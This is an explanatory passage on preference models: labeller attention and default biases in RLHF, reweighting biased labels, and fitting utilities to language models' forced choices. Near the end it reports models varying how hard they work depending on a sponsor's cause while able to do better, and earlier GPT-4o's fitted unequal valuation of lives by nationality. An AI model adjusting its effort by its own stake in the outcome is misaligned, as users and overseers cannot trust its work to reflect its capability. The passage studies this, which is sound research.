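Here R is the reward a labeller would assign after careful thought, and β measures how much attention the labeller gives the pair. The default η is a tendency to pick one answer whatever its merits, perhaps because it comes first or sounds confident. Xing bases the formula on an economic model in which taking in each unit of information reduces a person's utility by a fixed amount, and β is 1 divided by that amount.

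Take three answers, A, B and C, and suppose labellers compare each pair equally often. The last two columns of the table give two explanations for the same labels:

| Pair | Share choosing the first | Log-odds | Attention, if rewards are A 2, B 1, C 0 and there are no defaults | Default, if rewards are A 0, B 1, C 2 and attention is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| A or C | 60% | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.4 |
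| B or C | 88% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

Under the explanation in the fourth column, A is the best answer and the majority is right about every pair. The Bradley–Terry formula can't reproduce these labels, because the gap between A and C should be the sum of the other two gaps, 2.4, but the log-odds for that pair are only 0.4. The best-fitting scores are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, which ranks B first even though 60% of labellers prefer A to B.

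This happens because the fit matches each answer's total wins, much as maximum entropy IRL matches feature totals. With 100 labels for each pair, B wins 128 times and A wins 120 times. B's lead comes from its comparisons with C, where the difference is easy to see. More labels of the same kind would make the observer more confident in the wrong ranking.

A more flexible reward model would not help either. Xing proves that if attention and defaults can vary from pair to pair, every set of rewards fits the labels. The observer can choose any rewards and attention levels, then set each default to the value that fits the labels. The last column does this for the reverse ranking, in which C is the best answer. Labellers default so strongly to A over B, and to both over C, that they produce the same percentages.

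As in the Armstrong–Mindermann theorem, the ambiguity arises because one part of the model can be adjusted to fit any choices. Ruling out defaults would restore the ranking A, B, C, though A could still be worth 2 or 200. Some defaults are also easy to measure. For example, the observer can detect a tendency to pick the first answer by swapping the order. The effect of wording is harder to control. In a survey of 15 people for *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), one of two rewordings that kept a prompt's meaning significantly changed how harmful people rated it. A flaw that labellers never notice is the hardest to control for, because their choices give no evidence of it.

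### More attention instead of more labels

Extra labels can compensate for labellers' inattention, but it takes many of them. To be wrong at most 5% of the time about which of two answers is better, an observer needs at least 324 labels if the log-odds of a labeller choosing the better answer are 0.1. Halving the attention halves the log-odds and raises that minimum to about 1,300. Xing therefore recommends helping labellers see the differences that matter, for example through AI-assisted evaluation or a debate between two AI systems. He also recommends recording response times and being suspicious when labellers split evenly on a safety-relevant pair.

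To illustrate the value of response times, Xing reanalysed 31,854 choices in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. One choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference, because people took 2.2 seconds on average over ties and 1.4 seconds over the largest differences. People also varied sixfold in their sensitivity to the same difference. However, these differences were all visible, whereas a labeller who overlooks an error may take as long as she would over two equally good answers. Response times therefore seem less dependable than making the error easier to see.

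There is some evidence that real votes don't fit the Bradley–Terry formula. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. Xing analysed 15,001 of its votes on 74 pairs of models and found that 4.2% of the variation in log-odds was cyclic, meaning that no set of scores could reproduce it. Chance alone would produce about 2.5%, and would produce a share this large less than 1% of the time. Still, using scores anyway lost only 0.0034 bits per vote, and counting ties as half a win for each side weakened the result (p = 0.06). Pooling people with different tastes can also produce cyclic variation, so the votes don't show that attention is the cause.

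### A separate β for each comparison

If an observer can tell which labels are unreliable, she can give them a lower β. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use a language model as a judge of this. The judge reads the prompt, both answers and the labeller's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The β for that comparison is then

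β = 1 / [1 + exp(−k(θ − D))]

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, for example, a choice with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.95 and one with D = 0.8 gets 0.05. At the start of training, when all scores are equal, each comparison moves the scores in proportion to its β. Three biased labels would then pull with a combined strength of 0.15, against 0.95 for one sound label.

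D depends on the answer the labeller chose as well as on the question. One of the questions behind this research describes Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people pick the feminist bank teller, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If a labeller correctly picks "bank teller", β stays high, so the observer still learns from difficult questions.

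Horter and colleagues tested the method on two sets of such questions. One has 205 questions on eight biases: anchoring, overconfidence, sunk costs, neglect of base rates, neglect of sample size, and the conjunction, gambler's and regression fallacies. The other, CogBias, has about 29,000 cases covering 29 biases. The researchers turned each question into a choice between a sound and a biased answer and simulated labellers who preferred the biased one three times out of four. They then trained a small language model, Mistral 7B, on the resulting rewards:

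| Training | Sound answers, 205-question set | Sound answers, CogBias |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 41% | 42.4% |
| Same β for every comparison | 9–10% | about 1.7% |
| β set for each comparison | 49.2% | 67.6% |

Changing a fixed β made almost no difference, as expected, since β mostly rescales the rewards. With five biased labels for every sound one, the new method still reached 53.5% on CogBias. Its improvement over the untrained model on the smaller set was not significant, because there were only 21 test questions.

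The method worked only where the judge could recognize the bias. For the 21 biases in CogBias that the judge detected with over 85% accuracy, the share of sound answers rose by more than 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four biases it detected with less than 55% accuracy, the gain was at most one point. The method was compared only with fixed and random values of β, so the results don't show whether it does better than training directly on the judge's verdicts.

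A low β also doesn't quite fit a biased labeller, because it implies that her choices are close to random, whereas these labellers picked the wrong answer 75% of the time. In Xing's formula they have a strong default in favour of the biased answer. Lowering β makes the observer ignore that default without modelling it. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model discount what people say they prefer risks paternalism, but they defend doing so for biases that psychologists have documented over many years. That defence is stronger for the question about Linda's job than for questions of taste.

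### Weights for a single user

*The Missing Coefficients* uses comparisons to learn how one person trades off several known rewards, such as a story's clarity and expressiveness. The log-odds of preferring one answer are the weighted sum of the reward differences, divided by a temperature τ (the inverse of β). As with the commuter, choices determine only the ratios w/τ, and requiring the weights to add up to 1 separates them from τ.

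The method also rescales every comparison so that its largest reward difference is 1. Without an adjustable τ, every predicted probability would lie between 27% and 73%, even for a user who always chose the same way. The rescaling discards information about how far apart the answers' rewards were, and using a single τ assumes that the user is equally attentive to every pair.

The observer samples the posterior by MCMC and uses the average of the sampled weights to blend several versions of a language model, each trained for one reward. In tests with simulated users, after 100 comparisons, the blend beat an equal mixture in 92% of decided comparisons for radiology summaries, 77% for image captions and 64% for stories. The users liked answers from maximum-likelihood weights even more on all three tasks, although those weights varied more between samples of 100 comparisons.

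In simulations that followed the method's assumptions, the posterior's 90% intervals contained the true ratios w/τ 89% of the time after 10 comparisons. Intervals based on the prior alone contained them about as often and were about as wide, so the observer had learned little about the weights from those comparisons.

### Language models as choosers

The same methods apply when a language model makes the choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, described 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time, labelled A and B, and each model had to reply with only the letter of the outcome it would prefer. The researchers generally repeated each question ten times, swapped the order of the options, and calculated the percentage of answers that favoured each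 outcome in a pair.

They fitted these percentages with a Thurstonian model, which uses probit noise and gives each outcome its own average utility μ and standard deviation σ:

P(x over y) = Φ[(μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)]

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0 and both have a σ of 1, the model should choose the better one 76% of the time. If both have a σ of 0.2, it should almost never choose the worse one. Separate values of σ let the observer describe some outcomes as harder to evaluate than others, which the Bradley–Terry formula can't do.

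Larger models gave more decisive and more consistent answers. For the largest, fewer than 1% of randomly sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. The fitted utilities also predicted choices that were not used to fit them, and these predictions were more accurate for larger models. That test scores only which option wins more often, so it provides little evidence on whether the noise follows a normal distribution.

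The most widely discussed results are exchange rates between human lives. For each country, the researchers fitted the utility of saving N lives as a × log N + b. They concluded that OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Because the formula uses a logarithm, a modest gap in utility produces a large exchange rate. If two countries have the same a, a tenfold rate requires a gap of only a × log 10, the difference in utility between saving one person and saving ten in the same country.

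### Indifference or a habit of answering A

When asked to choose between options labelled A and B, language models sometimes give the same letter even after the options are swapped. Averaging over both orders turns this into an even split, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as indifference. GPT-4o answered A in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it consistently chose the money when they raised the sum to $10,000 and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. Averaging over the two orders also made the utilities better at predicting choices that hadn't been used to fit them.

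Neither result shows that the model is indifferent whenever it gives the same letter in both orders. Suppose its log-odds of answering A are 5 plus the utility advantage of option A, where the 5 represents a habit of answering A, and its preferred option has an advantage of 1. Without the habit, it would choose that option 73% of the time. With the habit, it chooses the option 99.8% of the time when it comes first and 1.8% when it comes second. The average over the two orders is 51%, which looks like indifference.

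An observer could recover the true advantage by averaging the log-odds, 6 and −4, instead of the percentages. But with ten questions in each order, the model would answer A all twenty times in about four cases out of five, and the observer would have no variation from which to estimate the log-odds. The car example therefore shows that GPT-4o's point of indifference lies between $1,000 and $10,000. Averaging would improve predictions whether or not the habit expresses anything, because it removes the habit from the data.

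Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, found that models often do have a leaning when they repeat a letter. They gave nine models 18 dilemmas, such as trade-offs at work, and asked each question 40 times, half in each order. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B every time in both orders. The researchers then gave three of the models other forms of access. The table shows Opus 4.8, with a decisiveness score that is 0 for even splits and 1 for always choosing the same side:

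| Access to Opus 4.8 | Dilemmas with the same majority letter in both orders | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription client | 61% | 0.34 |
| Direct access, no reasoning | 39% | 0.66 |
| Direct access, with reasoning | 22% | 0.64 |

A model that answered at random would repeat its majority letter on about 34% of dilemmas. DeepSeek V4 Flash did so on 100% without reasoning and 22% with it, and its decisiveness rose from 0.06 to 0.63. Won and colleagues don't treat the answers after reasoning as the models' true values, and reasoning may well create new preferences. But an observer who saw only the original answers would have called these models neutral on questions where they readily favor one option when they can reason. A safer test of indifference is to improve one option slightly, by much less than the steps between $1,000, $3,000 and $10,000, and see whether the model switches to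 it in both orders.

A forced choice can also make a model appear to have a preference. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare saving lives in 11 countries, the same ones as in the exchange-rate study. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale, it chose "No preference" for every pair.

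The two results are compatible, because someone with a very slight leaning can choose the neutral answer when it is available and still follow the leaning when it isn't. Mazeika and colleagues also note that GPT-4o may deny such preferences if asked outright. But the result with a neutral option undermines the tenfold exchange rate as a measure of how much the model values different lives, since the model can't treat them as equal in any single forced choice.

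Wording also affects choices, and swapping the options doesn't remove this effect. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of GPT-4o and a smaller version changed little when they translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them or used different labels. Later studies of other choices found more sensitivity. In *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026), the framing of the options affected the choices of Google's Gemma 4 about four times as much as their order did. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) reports that small changes to a prompt can strengthen or weaken a model's biases towards particular positions or letters, often for no apparent reason.

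### One ranking or several

Even with the prompt and order fixed, a single set of utilities may not be enough to describe a model's choices. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open-weight models to compare jokes, city populations, atomic half-lives, and people whom a runaway car might hit. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

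Their statistical test uses a condition that holds whenever all options are equally noisy. If x usually beats y and y usually beats z, then x should beat z at least as often as x beats y and at least as often as y beats z. The language models violated this condition far more than sampling error could explain. These violations don't rule out the Thurstonian model of Mazeika and colleagues, which can also violate the condition when options have different σ. A true cycle, where z also usually beats x, rules it out, because in that model the option with the higher μ wins more than half the time.

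Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model draws on several internally consistent rankings. Suppose it picks one of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB at random before each answer. It will then choose A over B two thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. Such a mixture often predicted withheld choices better than a single ranking.

The number of rankings varied widely. Gemma 4 31B needed one for the runaway car but about three for jokes. DeepSeek-R1 14B needed almost five for the car, although the method is unreliable at that number. Several models needed more than one ranking for half-lives, which have correct answers, so the extra rankings don't always represent competing values.

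### Whether the utilities predict anything else

Researchers have since applied the method to newer models and other topics. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) used it on all 10,296 pairs of 144 scenarios about education. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the fit on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. They asked about policies and about saving the lives of people of different religions, people of different nationalities, and animals of different species. The fitted utilities predicted 94% of withheld choices on average, and at least 89% for every model and topic.

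Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether the models would work harder for outcomes they had ranked highly. Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. Zhou and Ackerman told the model in the prompt that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund either an outcome near the top of its ranking or one near the bottom. Judges who couldn't see this promise preferred the work done for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, with a 95% interval of 48.7% to 53.6%.

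When told directly to make an effort, the models produced the preferred version 77% of the time, so they could have done better work. They also responded to some consequences. When the sponsor's cause was plainly harmful, their work won only 40% of comparisons with work done for no stated cause.

Mazeika and colleagues had found that utilities matched behaviour more closely when the behaviour was itself a choice. For example, when asked an open-ended question about which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The utilities therefore seem to predict which outcome a model will pick when asked, but not how hard it will work to bring that outcome about.
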